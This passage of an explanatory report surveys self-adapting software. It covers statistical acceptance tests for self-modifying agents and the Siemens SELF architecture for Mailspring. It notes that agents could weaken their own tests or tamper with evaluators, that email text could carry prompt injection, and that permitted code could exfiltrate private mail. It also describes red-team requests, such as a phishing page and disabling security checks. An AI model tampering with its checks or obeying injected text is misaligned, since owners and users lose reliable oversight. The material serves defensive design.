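A stricter approach is to accept no losses. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites part of itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to find when a program's quality depends on noisy measurements. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the probability that even one bad change passes in the whole series of tests.

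The host first chooses a score between 0 and 1 for each case, and a population of cases to draw from. The quality U of a version is its average score over that population. An agent may propose as many changes as it likes and screen them on development data. When it has selected a candidate, the host freezes the candidate and the current version so that neither can change during the test. It then runs both on the same freshly drawn cases. If μ_k is the quality of candidate k minus that of the current version, the host adopts the candidate only if the test rejects the hypothesis

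μ_k ≤ 0

at level α_k. This means that a candidate that is no better than the current version has a probability of at most α_k of passing.

For a series with no fixed end, Wu and colleagues suggest the levels

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)],

where δ is the risk budget and k counts every test begun, including those that fail. With δ = 0.05, the first test has a level of 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), all the terms in the sum cancel except the first, and the levels add up to exactly δ even if the series never ends.

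The theorem is that the probability of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ. The proof uses the union bound. A false adoption occurs at test k if μ_k ≤ 0 and the host adopts the candidate. This has probability at most α_k, so the probability of at least one false adoption is at most α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + …, which is δ.

The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent. The agent can use earlier results to choose its next proposal, as long as each test remains valid given everything that happened before it. It also follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, quality never falls. Comparing each candidate with the current version is safe here, unlike under Reset, because without a margin there are no tolerated losses to accumulate.

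Wu and colleagues tried the method on numerical integration, in which a program estimates the area under a curve by cutting it into slices. They used 36 curves and seven settings for the number of slices, from 8 to 64. They measured a version's quality as the share of curves for which its error stayed within a given tolerance. Each run started with 16 slices and had 40 rounds. Each round proposed a setting one or two places up or down the list of seven, and a screening test compared it with the current setting on eight randomly drawn curves. One policy adopted every proposal that passed this screening. Others added a second, larger test on up to 1,024 fresh draws. The researchers did 2,000 runs for each of two tolerances, 0.001 and 0.0001.

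At a tolerance of 0.001, the policy that relied on screening alone adopted at least one non-improving change in 76.5 percent of runs, and all of those runs included a change that made the program worse. The Statistical Gödel Machine adopted no such changes in 2,000 runs. Its final settings solved 77.7 percent of the problems, compared with 75.8 percent for screening alone, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons.

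The reduction in mistakes came mostly from the second test, not from the shrinking levels. A policy that ran the same kind of test at a constant 5 percent level also made no mistakes, and it needed slightly fewer comparisons. At the stricter tolerance, screening alone made no mistakes, so the extra testing brought no benefit.

In a second, artificial experiment, the risk budget did matter. Non-improving changes were accepted in 3.35 to 3.95 percent of runs with the constant 5 percent level, and in 0.15 to 0.20 percent with the Statistical Gödel Machine. Nearly all of these changes had no effect on quality. The stricter method also accepted fewer useful changes. When even the best available improvements were small, it accepted about 0.3 of them per run, compared with 1.3 for the constant level. A host would have to consider whether avoiding changes that mostly do nothing is worth losing useful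 ones.

### How much evidence a test needs

Wu and colleagues give a formula for the number of cases that is sufficient. If the candidate's true gain is μ, a standard test detects it with probability at least 1 − β whenever

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))².

For the tenth test, with a gain of five percentage points, a risk budget of 0.05 and a detection probability of 80 percent, α_10 = 0.05/110. So 1/α_10 = 2,200, and the two square roots are about 2.77 and 1.27. The square of their sum is about 16.3. Multiplying this by 2/0.05², or 800, gives about 13,000 paired observations, each a case on which the host runs both versions. At thirty appointments a week, the physiotherapist would need more than eight years to collect them.

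Later tests need only slightly more cases, because the level appears in the formula only through the square root of a logarithm. The fiftieth test needs about 16,600. The size of the gain matters much more. Detecting a one-point gain at the tenth test takes about 327,000 cases, 25 times as many as detecting a five-point gain.

These numbers are enough for any scores between 0 and 1, however widely the scores vary, but a host can often manage with far fewer. Suppose the two versions' results differ on 5 percent of all cases, and the new version is right in every one of those. A test that counts only the cases where the results differ can then accept the new version after twelve of them, because twelve wins in a row would have a probability of at most 1 in 4,096 if the new version were no better. Running about 300 cases would give an 80 percent chance of finding those twelve.

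Most adaptations of ordinary software leave most results exactly as they were, so they would fail the Statistical Gödel Machine's test. Coloring appointments by patient, for example, doesn't improve the reminders, so a score for the old behavior stays the same. For existing features, the host needs a noninferiority test instead. Because that test allows losses within a margin, each feature also needs a fixed baseline to prevent bio-creep. If the two versions agree on 766 randomly drawn cases in a row, the host can rule out a loss of one percentage point or more, even at the tenth test's significance level of 1 in 2,200.

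### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem concerns one fixed measure of quality. If the host combines the speed and accuracy of the e-mail component into a single score, and each update adds more for speed than it subtracts for accuracy, the score rises twenty times, consistent with the theorem, while accuracy falls from 95 to 79 percent. The risk budget also counts a change that has no effect as equal to one that deletes invoices, so the host needs separate rules for rare but serious damage.

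The agent must not be able to change the evaluator. Wu and colleagues require that no candidate can alter the scoring, the selection of cases or the record of how much budget remains. Restarting the program must not reset the count of tests either. The earlier guarantee does not cover an agent's decision to rewrite a test it considers obsolete.

The cases also have to represent those that the program will handle. A calendar that performs well on a winter's home visits may fail when the physiotherapist travels abroad with the team. Feng and colleagues examined an extreme form of this problem, in which the ranking of the versions kept changing. Their error-controlling policy approved versions that looked better only at the time of the test, and it ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 percent. Keeping the first version would have given 77.3 percent.

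### Tests that a host can check at any time

An ordinary test requires the host to fix the number of cases in advance. If it keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good, the real error rate rises above the stated one. Anytime-valid tests remove this restriction, and Wu and colleagues used one in the integration experiment.

Such a test works like a series of bets that the new version is better. The host begins with an imaginary stake of 1. After each case it multiplies the stake by 1 + λX, where X is the new version's score minus the old one's and λ is the fraction of the stake that it bets. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The host can check the stake after every case and accept the new version as soon as the stake reaches 1/α, so a large improvement can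 pass early. For the tenth test, the stake has to reach 2,200. With λ = 0.2, that takes 43 clear wins in a row, or more if the new version sometimes loses.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, July 2026) applies this idea to an agent that edits its own instructions, tools and working limits while its language model stays fixed. For each proposed edit, the old and new agents work on the same tasks under matching conditions. A statistical gate calculates a lower bound on the improvement that holds whenever it is checked, and records the decision and the budget used. If the evidence is too weak, the agent keeps the old version.

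The main addition is a correction for changes that the edit causes. After an edit to a calendar, its owner may use it differently, so the cases collected before the edit may no longer be representative. Sengupta's gate estimates how far the edit shifts conditions by comparing the two agents' scores, then subtracts a penalty from the lower bound. It lowers the bound further if performance has been changing over time.

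The statistical tools come from published theorems, but Sengupta does not prove that the combination is safe. The size of the penalty depends on how strongly an edit affects later conditions, which someone has to know or assume. It is also unclear whether the limit on total risk holds when the agent proposing the edits can exploit weaknesses in the test.

The acceptance rule compares each edit with the version currently in use and accepts the edit if the corrected lower bound is above zero, or below zero by no more than a set tolerance. Any tolerance greater than zero brings back the weakness of Reset, because small losses could add up over many edits.

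Sengupta also tested the wider system on 52 programming tasks. It raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another, in a single run each. But Sengupta left the gate for self-edits out of these runs because it took too long, so the results don't measure how well the gate prevents harmful changes.

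## An e-mail client that users could change: the Siemens case study

A host can use a statistical test to judge whether a change makes a program worse, but it must also decide which changes users may request and which parts of the program a coding agent may touch. The most complete published design for those decisions comes from Dong and colleagues at Siemens and Saarland University, who developed an architecture called SELF and added it to Mailspring, an open-source desktop e-mail client. Their November 2026 study covers every stage between a user's request and the running program and reports the outcomes of 28 requests.

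Mailspring suited the experiment for several reasons. Its users propose features on a public forum and vote on them, which gave the researchers requests from actual users. It also handles private messages and passwords, so a careless change could do real harm. It runs on the user's own computer, mostly as TypeScript and React code inside Electron, a framework for building desktop programs with web technology. A changed part can be rebuilt in seconds and usually takes effect when a window is reloaded.

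Dong and colleagues divide the evolution of software into search, which produces possible solutions, and selection, which decides which of them survive. Normally the maker searches, and customers select by staying or leaving. With SELF, the host sets limits, the user and a coding agent search within them, and the user keeps or undoes the result. The agent edits the application's existing source code, whereas the prototype SelfEvolve adds separate functions to a running program.

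The host specifies these limits in its adaptation envelope, in a form that can be checked. An envelope can restrict which files change, what new code can do (whether it may use the network, for example), how components depend on one another, and what the application is for. Some of these limits can be written as plain sentences. Dong and colleagues give the example of a pricing application, which should help people calculate prices and not turn into a video player.

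### One request in seven steps

One forum request, with 15 votes, was for a custom notification sound. In the first step, the user types such a request into a panel inside Mailspring. The panel shows progress and has an undo button, but it shows no code, because the researchers did not want users to have to become developers.

In the second step, the request goes to the adaptation kernel, the program that controls the process. The kernel runs separately from Mailspring, so a kernel failure cannot damage the user's mail, and the kernel never needs the account passwords. A research agent, which can read the source code but not edit it, works out what the user wants and whether the envelope permits it. If something essential is missing, the agent asks the user. It did this for four of the 28 requests, but it accepted this one without asking.

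In the third step, the research agent turns the request into a specification. It writes down the intended behavior, the relevant parts of the program, its assumptions and the criteria the finished change must meet. The kernel passes the specification to a sandbox, a workspace isolated from the running program.

A second agent, the developer agent, then builds the change in the sandbox (step four). For the notification sound, it changed five files, adding 136 lines of feature code and 295 lines of tests and removing eight lines. Both agents were GitHub Copilot running GPT-6.1 Sol.

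In the fifth step, the kernel checks the resulting code against the envelope and runs the host's tests. The sound feature failed this validation twice, and each time the developer agent received the error messages and fixed the code. In step six, the kernel stored the version that passed, with its test results and provenance record. Only stored versions can become active, so code cannot move directly from the sandbox into the user's program.

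In the seventh step, the kernel switched Mailspring to the new version, six minutes and fifteen seconds after the user's request. It also recorded the change where agents can consult it for later requests. The user could now choose a notification sound in Mailspring, but the sound did not play, even though every check had passed.

### Why the kernel applies the envelope twice

The kernel checks the request against the envelope in step two and the finished code in step five, because an acceptable request can lead to unacceptable code. To play a sound, for instance, an agent might download it from a website or start another program on the user's computer, although the user asked for neither.

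Checking only the code would not be enough either. In one test, the researchers requested a tool to send mass security alerts that look like a Microsoft login page. The code for that could closely resemble the code for any other e-mail template, so the problem is clear only from the tool's purpose. Early rejection also saves time. SELF took between 15 and 65 seconds to decline a request, but more than three minutes to build even the quickest adaptation.

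In Mailspring, the kernel can decline a request on three grounds. An out-of-scope request has nothing to do with e-mail. A harmful one conflicts with security, privacy or safety. An infeasible one may be reasonable, but the agent could not carry it out correctly without touching something the envelope protects. Dong and colleagues keep infeasible requests separate because they may show the host where to extend the envelope.

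### What the agent may edit and import

The researchers based the boundary on Mailspring's existing folders. Agents may edit the TypeScript and React application code, its internal packages, its visual styles and related tests. They may not edit the synchronization engine, which exchanges mail with the servers, or Electron's main process, which controls the whole application. They also may not change the list of outside libraries, the build and test infrastructure, or SELF itself. The kernel checks every attempted edit and rejects any outside the permitted folders.

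An agent could still do damage from inside a permitted file, so the kernel also checks which modules new code imports. Allowing almost none would be safest, but then the agent could build very little. SELF therefore permits Mailspring's own modules, the libraries Mailspring already uses and some harmless system modules. It rejects modules for starting other programs, networking and asynchronous file access, as well as any module whose name the code computes at runtime. An agent cannot add a new library, even one better suited to the task.

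In the sandbox, the agents also have no command line or network access. They work on a separate branch of the code and start a fresh session for each adaptation. SELF treats the contents of e-mails as data, never as instructions, because a stranger could send a message with text meant for a coding agent.

After each edit to a TypeScript file, the kernel runs a linter, a program that searches source code for suspicious patterns without executing it. Its security rules flag, for example, code that generates and runs other code. Agents unexpectedly kept getting stuck on this check because Mailspring's own code already contained 184 violations of these rules. The linter examines whole files, so an agent that edited a file with an existing violation failed the check over a fault that it hadn't introduced and that was outside its task.

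The kernel now records the existing findings before each adaptation and counts only new ones. Other hosts with old code will probably need something similar. Since the rule allows no new findings, small violations cannot add up over a series of adaptations the way small losses of accuracy did under the Reset policy.

After the developer agent has finished editing, the kernel runs the slower checks. It inspects the imports again, checks that the program's data types are consistent, and runs the linter and Mailspring's full test suite. The agent has up to ten rounds to repair any failures. If a checking tool is missing or broken, the candidate fails. The kernel repeats the validation just before saving a version.

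One weakness in this arrangement is that agents can edit related tests. They cannot change the test infrastructure, but Dong and colleagues describe no rule against weakening an existing test. Wu and colleagues' statistical guarantee required that no candidate could alter its own evaluation. A host could come closer to meeting that requirement by letting agents add tests but not change existing ones without approval.

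SELF saves each successful version as a checkpoint in Git, a version-control program, and packages the changed files as a release. If the release passes a smoke test, which checks whether it works at all, the kernel switches the active-release pointer to it, and Mailspring loads the changed files from there. To roll back, the kernel restores the previous pointer. The undo button reverses only the most recent adaptation, so the prototype avoids the harder problem of removing an early change that later ones depend on.

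### What permitted code can still do

Dong and colleagues acknowledge a gap in these controls, which is that code in the permitted area can still call Mailspring's own functions, including those for network requests and account data. According to *Application Architecture*, Mailspring's guide for developers, application code can look up the user's accounts, query the stored mail, and create, edit and send drafts. The *DatabaseStore* page of the same documentation states that the mail database is available in every application window.

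One of the requests that SELF carried out was for saved searches, an adaptation with good reason to query stored mail. A faulty or malicious adaptation could use the same query to collect private messages and send them to someone in an ordinary e-mail, without needing a forbidden module or a protected file. Undoing the adaptation might not stop the sending immediately, because Mailspring writes queued operations to disk to make sure they eventually run.

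Many useful adaptations of an e-mail client need these functions, so the host cannot simply forbid them. It could instead use a run-time monitor that blocks outgoing mail from the adapted code unless the user has pressed the send button. SELF inspects code before it runs, and Dong and colleagues list observing adaptations in operation as an open problem.

### What happened to the 28 requests

The researchers went through the feature suggestions on Mailspring's forum as of October 29, 2026, in order of votes. They kept the first 15 that described a visible, everyday change to the desktop client and were understandable from the original post, and excluded none for being difficult. They also added all eight suggestions that Mailspring's maintainers had explicitly turned down, and wrote five requests that SELF ought to refuse.

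Each request ran once, starting from the same clean version of Mailspring. The developer agent had ten minutes to build a candidate. The researchers then tried each activated change with a test account.

| Source of the requests | Submitted | Declined | Admitted | Activated | Worked as asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum users | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Suggestions the maintainers had turned down | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
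| Written by the researchers to test the boundary | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 10 |

The twelve activated adaptations took a median of seven minutes, ranging from just over three to more than fourteen. The median change affected five files and added 144 lines of feature code, along with about twice as many lines of tests. Some changes were tiny, such as one requested with 24 votes that let users reply from a different account. The agent rewrote a single condition for it, since Mailspring already had most of the necessary code. The thirteenth admitted request, for a junk filter that learns from the user, exceeded the ten-minute limit after the agent had written 685 lines, so SELF restored the workspace and activated nothing.

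Eleven of the twelve adaptations failed validation at least once before they passed, so the automatic checks caught errors. None needed more than three of the ten repairs allowed.

Twelve adaptations are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of what users want, with ten successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 52 and 98 percent. The researchers also looked mainly at whether each new feature worked. The evidence on whether Mailspring's earlier features still worked comes from its existing test suite, which may not cover every function people rely on.

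SELF rejected all five requests designed to test its boundary, each within 24 seconds. The requests were for the fake login page, a weather radar, cryptocurrency mining, a file server open to the internet and a way to turn off SELF's security checks. This is encouraging, but five cases are too few to establish a low error rate. A system that accepted 45 percent of such requests would still reject five in a row about one time in twenty.

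The purpose of the five requests was also fairly obvious. A more careful attacker might ask first for a template editor, then for personalized bulk messages, and then for a button styled like another company's. SELF stopped all five requests at admission, so they didn't test whether the import checks and the linter would stop hostile code.

### A narrow boundary or a wide one

All ten genuine requests that SELF declined were infeasible under the envelope. Eight would have required changes to the synchronization engine and two to the main process. Five of the ten came from the forum, including the three most popular requests there. These five had received 268 of the 413 votes cast for all 15 forum requests, or 65 percent.

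Much of that figure comes from one request, with 178 votes, to make Mailspring's conversation view optional so that messages appear one by one. Without it, declined requests would have 90 of the remaining 235 votes, or 38 percent. SELF concluded that an agent without access to the engine could produce only "an incomplete UI-only approximation".

An older Mailspring help page, *How do I disable threading conversation view*, gives the background. Mailspring grew out of Nylas Mail, whose connection to mail servers let it move or label a whole conversation but not a single message. Mailspring now connects to the servers directly, so the maintainers thought a view of individual messages should be possible in the future. When SELF refused, it was therefore judging what an agent could do inside the envelope, and the feature itself remains possible.

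The same history probably explains another declined request, for a way to move or delete a single message within a conversation. If so, one old design decision in a protected component blocked two requests that together had 204 votes, nearly half the total.

A wider boundary would have let an agent attempt these changes, but a mistake in the synchronization engine could delete or misplace mail on the server, and restoring the old code would not bring it back. The host's programmers could instead add one well-tested function for moving a single message and let adaptations call it, without opening the rest of the engine. Dong and colleagues recommend using declined requests in roughly this way, as evidence of where users need a wider boundary. They add that new risks may give the host reason to narrow it again.

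The eight suggestions that Mailspring's maintainers had rejected show a different limit of the envelope. SELF also rejected five of them, three for the same architectural reasons as the maintainers and two for technical reasons the maintainers had not given. It accepted the other three because the maintainers' objections had concerned the product, not its safety.

One of those cases worked out well. A user disliked how the dark theme inverted image colors, which the maintainers considered correct. The agent removed eleven lines of styling and added two, and the change affected nobody else. In another case, a user asked for a button to check for new mail, which the maintainers had rejected as redundant because new mail arrives automatically. The agent built the button anyway. It works but has no visible effect, and the study counts it among the ten adaptations that worked as asked.

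A list of protected folders and forbidden imports doesn't describe what makes a good e-mail client, so a host that cares about design decisions has to put them in the envelope or in the documents the research agent reads. The agent could then have told the user that the button was unnecessary and let the user decide. A host that takes its design seriously might want to be able to veto the dark theme, while another would welcome it because it resolves a complaint.

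### Tests that share the code's assumptions

The notification sound failed because Mailspring's content security policy, which restricts where the program can load content from, blocked sound files stored on the user's computer. The agent's tests did not reveal this because they used a simulated audio player, in which the sound played correctly.

Programmers call such a stand-in a mock. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a test that uses one is only as reliable as the mock's imitation of what it replaces. Coding agents seem to rely on mocks more than other contributors do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million saved code changes from 2025. Coding agents added mocks in 36 percent of their changes that touched tests, compared with 26 percent for other contributors.

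The other partial failure was support for Markdown, a shorthand for formatting text. The envelope prohibited new libraries, so the agent reused a simple Markdown reader that Mailspring already contained. The agent's tests confirmed that basic formatting worked, but they did not cover tables, task lists or crossed-out text, none of which worked. The ban on new libraries contributed to the failure, because an agent with access to a full Markdown library might well have succeeded.

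Dong and colleagues attribute both failures to an agent's tests sharing the assumptions of its code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured a closely related effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five language models solve programming tasks, kept faulty solutions whose errors were not too obvious, and asked the models for tests. Tests written in the same session as the faulty code detected about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written in a new session from the task description alone.

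The difference appeared in all five models. Neither the number of tests nor how much of the code they ran explained it, and asking the models to reason step by step after seeing the code did not remove it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98 percent of the tests that models wrote from faulty code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Models trained to reason at length tended to write more tests that accepted the faulty behavior as correct.

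Konstantinou and colleagues used relatively small models, but larger ones have similar trouble. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite ten Linux programs from their manuals. One was make, a tool that builds other programs from source code. The new version passed all the agents' own tests and eventually more than 20 audits by agents that had not written it. But when the researchers first used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, they found that it could build little beyond a simple C program. Repairs took about another week.

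In another of the ten, the text viewer `less`, eleven options had no effect. The defects went undetected through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the agents' tests checked only that a program accepted an option, much as a test of the sound feature might check only that Mailspring saved the user's choice.

Having a separate agent test the code can catch more faults. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had one agent write small web services and test them. A second agent, which used the same model but couldn't see the first agent's conversation, wrote tests from the specification and then added more after reading the code. On average, the first agent's tests detected 85.1 percent of 46 deliberately inserted faults, and the second agent's detected 95.4 percent.

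A tester from a different provider detected no more than the builder did, but the experiment compared only one pair of models. All the builder's programs were correct, so the improvement came from testing behavior that the builder's own tests had missed. The study therefore does not measure how well a separate tester catches a misunderstanding that affects both the code and its tests.

When Sion and April used the separate tests to decide on release, they blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Six of those blocks came from an error in the researchers' own test software, but the other eight remained after they corrected it. A host that followed this approach would need a way for the builder to dispute a test, and a person to settle the dispute.

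SELF already has a suitable place for such a tester. The research agent writes the acceptance criteria before any code exists, so a fresh agent could turn them into tests without seeing the developer agent's work. That might have been enough to catch the Markdown problem, since someone who reads "Markdown support" and knows nothing about the simple reader may well try a table. It probably would not have caught the missing notification sound, because the second agent could also have used a simulated audio player. Only a test in the running client, with its real security policy, would have revealed that no sound played. Dong and colleagues recommend such tests, along with user feedback.

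### Adaptations that never met

Each request in the study ran only once. A coding agent may write different code the next time it receives the same request, so the results do not show how reliably SELF could repeat its successes. More importantly for behavioral drift, every run started from a clean copy of Mailspring, so no adaptation had to work alongside another, and nobody kept using a variant over several weeks. The study therefore could not produce a failure like the one in the physiotherapist's calendar, which lost its reminders because the sixth request changed something the fourth depended on.

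Even so, the adaptations overlapped considerably. Seven of the twelve changed the same configuration file, and three changed the same part of the sidebar. If a user chose two of the twelve at random, the chance that both would change that file is about one in three (21 in 66). If the user chose four, the chance that at least two would change it is about 85 percent.

Two changes to one file do not necessarily conflict, since each may just add its own setting to a list. When one user makes requests one after another, the agent also starts from the current variant and can see what earlier adaptations did. The overlap matters more when Mailspring's makers release a new version that changes the same file, or when the user wants to remove an early adaptation and keep the later ones. Problems can also arise without any overlap, for example when two adaptations in separate files rely on the same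 stored data.

The agent-written tests may be more useful at this stage than they were at the start. They stay with the adaptation, and Dong and colleagues suggest rerunning them whenever a new upstream release arrives, to check that the feature still behaves as it did. A host could also rerun them after every later adaptation. But the tests would still miss the faults they missed the first time. The Markdown tests would pass while tables remained broken, and the tests that use a simulated audio player would pass even though the user hears no sound.

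## Other prototypes and studies with users

SELF lets a coding agent edit Mailspring's existing files, so two adaptations can conflict in the same file. A host can prevent this by allowing the agent only to add code. *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari, 2026) describes a prototype that works this way. Other prototypes restrict the agent to the interface, or to components that the host has approved. Each restriction prevents some kinds of drift but makes some requests impossible to fulfill.

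### Adding functions without editing old ones

A program that uses SelfEvolve keeps a library of functions, each with a description that a language model can read. When a user asks for something, a dispatcher (also a language model) looks for a function that already does it. If there is none, the system writes one. In the main example, a user asks for the eigenvalues of a matrix when the program can only multiply matrices.

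The dispatcher turns the request into a function name and a short requirement. A model uses these to write tests with inputs and expected results, and then writes the function, which may call older ones such as the matrix multiplication. The system runs the tests, and another model, the adjudicator, reads the results. A failure leads to feedback and a new round. After a pass, a model uses the finished code to write a second set of tests for unusual inputs. A function that passes both sets enters the library, and the user can call it without restarting the program. The system gives up after six rounds.

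Fahim and colleagues ran eleven tasks five times each, using GPT-4.1. The new functions passed the researchers' own tests in 51 of 55 runs. Of three rival systems, AutoGen did best, with 17 successful runs, and AgentCoder had none. The rival systems are meant for developers who supply technical specifications and integrate the code themselves, so the gap probably reflects how well each system can navigate an existing program more than how well it writes code.

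Without the step that writes tests first, SelfEvolve succeeded in 40 of 55 runs (72.7 percent) and needed an average of 4.7 rounds instead of 2.2. That version had only tests written with the code in view, a kind that Konstantinou and colleagues found to be worse at catching faults. It also had one check fewer, so the order of writing may not explain the whole difference. Even in the full version, each round generates new tests along with new code, so a correct test that the function failed can disappear in the next round.

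Old behavior can change even when nobody edits the old code. Fahim and colleagues kept their tasks independent and did no regression testing. If the physiotherapist's ten-day repeat were a new function that stored appointments in a form the old reminder function could not read, patients with weekly appointments would still get reminders, but patients on the ten-day pattern would not. The dispatcher could also cause drift. Every new function comes with an instruction about when to call it, so a request that used to reach an old function might now reach a new one.

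The boundary also excludes ordinary requests. Hiding canceled appointments or removing the advertising panel means changing code that already exists.

### Requests in the user's own words

The requests in the SelfEvolve experiments were fairly technical. One specified the function to create, the data file to read and a setting to control the result. *ReqEvolve* (Fahim and Ferrari, 2026) added a stage that accepts requests such as "I want to discover people to connect with".

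Fixed rules first check whether the request names who wants the feature, what it should do and why. If something is missing, a model writes clarifying questions and answers them itself, choosing the most plausible answer from the surrounding code. It then turns the completed request into acceptance criteria. In the example, the criteria require a list of suggested profiles for a user with connections and an empty list for a user without any. The rest of the pipeline resembles SelfEvolve's.

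SELF's research agent asked the user when something essential was missing. Fahim and Ferrari instead assume that people find it easier to react to a working feature than to answer questions, which makes the user responsible for noticing a wrong guess.

They tested the system with 72 requests for 18 small Python projects, which they had written themselves, and ran each request four times. They compared it with SpecFix, which repairs unclear specifications before generating code, and with a replica of SelfEvolve.

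| Kind of task | ReqEvolve | SpecFix | SelfEvolve replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with a project's existing classes | 120 of 128 | 103 of 128 | 71 of 128 |
| Build on functions generated earlier | 36 of 48 | 19 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| Analyze data files | 101 of 112 | 81 of 112 | 61 of 112 |
| All runs | 257 of 288 (89.2%) | 203 of 288 (70.5%) | 163 of 288 (56.6%) |

The replica's 56.6 percent is well below SelfEvolve's original 92.7 percent, but the requests and scoring were different. ReqEvolve did worst on tasks that built on earlier generated functions, and a variant with many adaptations would consist partly of such functions. In 14 of its 31 failed runs, the new code did not use classes or functions that it should have used. Over several months, repeated failures of this kind would produce the kind of duplication that left the physiotherapist's calendar with three separate calculations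 of an appointment's date.

A language model scored the results against two to four yes-or-no criteria per request. A researcher rechecked 267 of its verdicts on the three systems and agreed with 221, or 83 percent. Vague requests succeeded slightly more often than clear ones (93.2 percent against 87.5), probably because more programs count as a correct answer to a vague request. But a program can satisfy the wording of a request and still differ from what the user had in mind.

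Fahim and Ferrari propose releasing each new function in two stages. The user who asked for it can try it immediately, before any developer has checked it. Developers then inspect its code and logs before anyone else gets it. Like SelfEvolve, ReqEvolve has no regression tests, and Fahim and Ferrari warn that a new function could break older ones through shared data.

### Changing only the interface

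MorphGUI, a prototype from the Politecnico di Torino, rewrites parts of an application's interface. In *MorphGUI*, Calò, Sillano and De Russis (2026) tried it on a calendar. The user selects one component or the whole interface and fills in two fields, "What it should do" and "How it should appear". The language model GPT-4o then writes new interface code, which the calendar compiles and displays without reloading the page or losing the user's data. According to the project page, e-Lite's *MorphGUI*, the user can click "Previous" to return to an earlier configuration or "Restore" to return to the last stable state.

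According to e-Lite, the application's core functions do not change, but users reach those functions through the interface, and a rewritten header could lose the button that creates an appointment. Calò and colleagues suggest automated tests for such losses as future work.

The researchers invited 18 people to try the calendar over video calls. Half worked in technology, and four knew nothing about language models. Each participant received pictures of a simple and a complex calendar and tried to make the standard calendar match each one, with up to ten attempts and twenty minutes per task. They then scored how closely the results matched the pictures in layout, colors, navigation and the display of events.

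The average match was 74.7 percent for the simple calendar and 70.2 percent for the complex one. Participants finished the complex task faster, in 13.6 minutes on average compared with 16.7, but they had all practiced on the simple task first. Scores showed no clear relation to previous experience with language models, although 18 people are too few to rule one out.

Most of the participants' difficulties were with phrasing requests. They put nearly half of their instructions about appearance, such as a request for round buttons, into the field for function. Several wanted sample requests to start from. Two suggested that the system highlight the elements it was changing, which would also show users where to look for mistakes.

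### Testing a separate build for each user

Wang and colleagues can allow changes to any part of a mobile app because the vendor builds each user's version. Their testing tool, Aladdin, derives tests from the user's request and runs them on the finished app in a simulated phone.

It first has to find the new feature. Suppose a user has asked for a notes app in Bengali. A language model rates the promising buttons on each screen between 0.2 and 1, according to how likely they are to lead to a language menu. A path of d steps then receives the geometric mean of its ratings,

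Γ = (γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γ_d)^(1/d).

In the researchers' example, "Settings" is rated 0.8. Inside it, "App" is rated 0.8 and "Appearance" 0.6, so Aladdin tries "App" first. The only promising button there is rated 0.2, which gives that path a score of (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2)^(1/3), or about 0.50. The path through "Appearance" scores (0.8 × 0.6)^(1/2), or about 0.69, so Aladdin goes back, opens "Appearance" and finds the language menu.

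Next, the model writes a script that checks whether Bengali is on the list and selects it. Finally, it compares the screens before and after the selection and writes checks for the expected difference, such as a heading that now appears in Bengali.

To test Aladdin, Wang and colleagues collected 34 requests from Google Play reviews and prepared 80 correct and 64 faulty builds of six open-source Android apps. Aladdin rejected 57 of the faulty builds and 15 of the correct ones. A test took about four minutes on average.

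The effect of these error rates on a vendor depends on how often its coding agent succeeds. If 850 of 1,000 builds are correct and the rates stay the same, Aladdin will accept about 16 of the 150 faulty builds and reject about 159 of the correct ones. Only about 2 percent of the delivered builds would be faulty, but more than half of the rejected builds would be correct. Without a cheap way to recheck rejected builds, the vendor would leave many users waiting for features that already work.

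Aladdin was weakest when a feature ran but gave the wrong result, such as a new sort button that puts notes in the wrong order. In a separate test of the final step, it recognized 18 of 25 such builds. Its checks also depend on what appears on the screen, so it could confirm that Mailspring offers a choice of notification sounds but would probably not discover that none of them plays.

The larger gap is that a test derived from a request doesn't check behavior the request leaves out. For example, a test derived from the physiotherapist's request for a ten-day repeat would not check reminders, so the vendor would also have to rerun tests from every earlier request.

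### Interfaces built from approved parts

The strictest boundary is to let the model write no code. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) presents an open format in which an agent describes a screen as data and the application builds the screen from a catalog of approved components. In August 2026, version 0.9.1 of A2UI was in production use, but its makers still called the project an early-stage public preview.

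According to A2UI's documentation page *Catalogs*, an application tells the agent which catalogs of components and functions it supports. A catalog specifies which properties each component must have and where it may appear. A card showing a flight's status, for example, needs a flight number and can appear only in a column or a list. The agent's software checks the model's output against the catalog, and the application draws each component with its own code. The basic catalog has 18 components, such as text fields, sliders and tabs, and 14 functions for tasks like formatting dates. Applications can replace these or add their own.

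Because the catalog limits what an agent can use, a host can test each component once for all users and repair a faulty one everywhere at the same time. The agent also cannot add its own scripts or network calls. But a screen made entirely of approved components can still be wrong. The agent might show last week's fare on the flight card, or connect a button labeled "Save" to a function that cancels the booking, so the host still has to check whether the components' content and connections make sense.

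It also limits what users can have. The physiotherapist could get a list without canceled appointments, but not a ten-day repeat unless the host had already built a function for it. InfoQ (2026) reports a complaint on Reddit that the catalog model would make every interface look the same. As a compromise, the software architect Brian Love suggested that the application add dynamic overlays to a fixed catalog and fall back on a predictable display when validation fails.

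### What people notice when software changes

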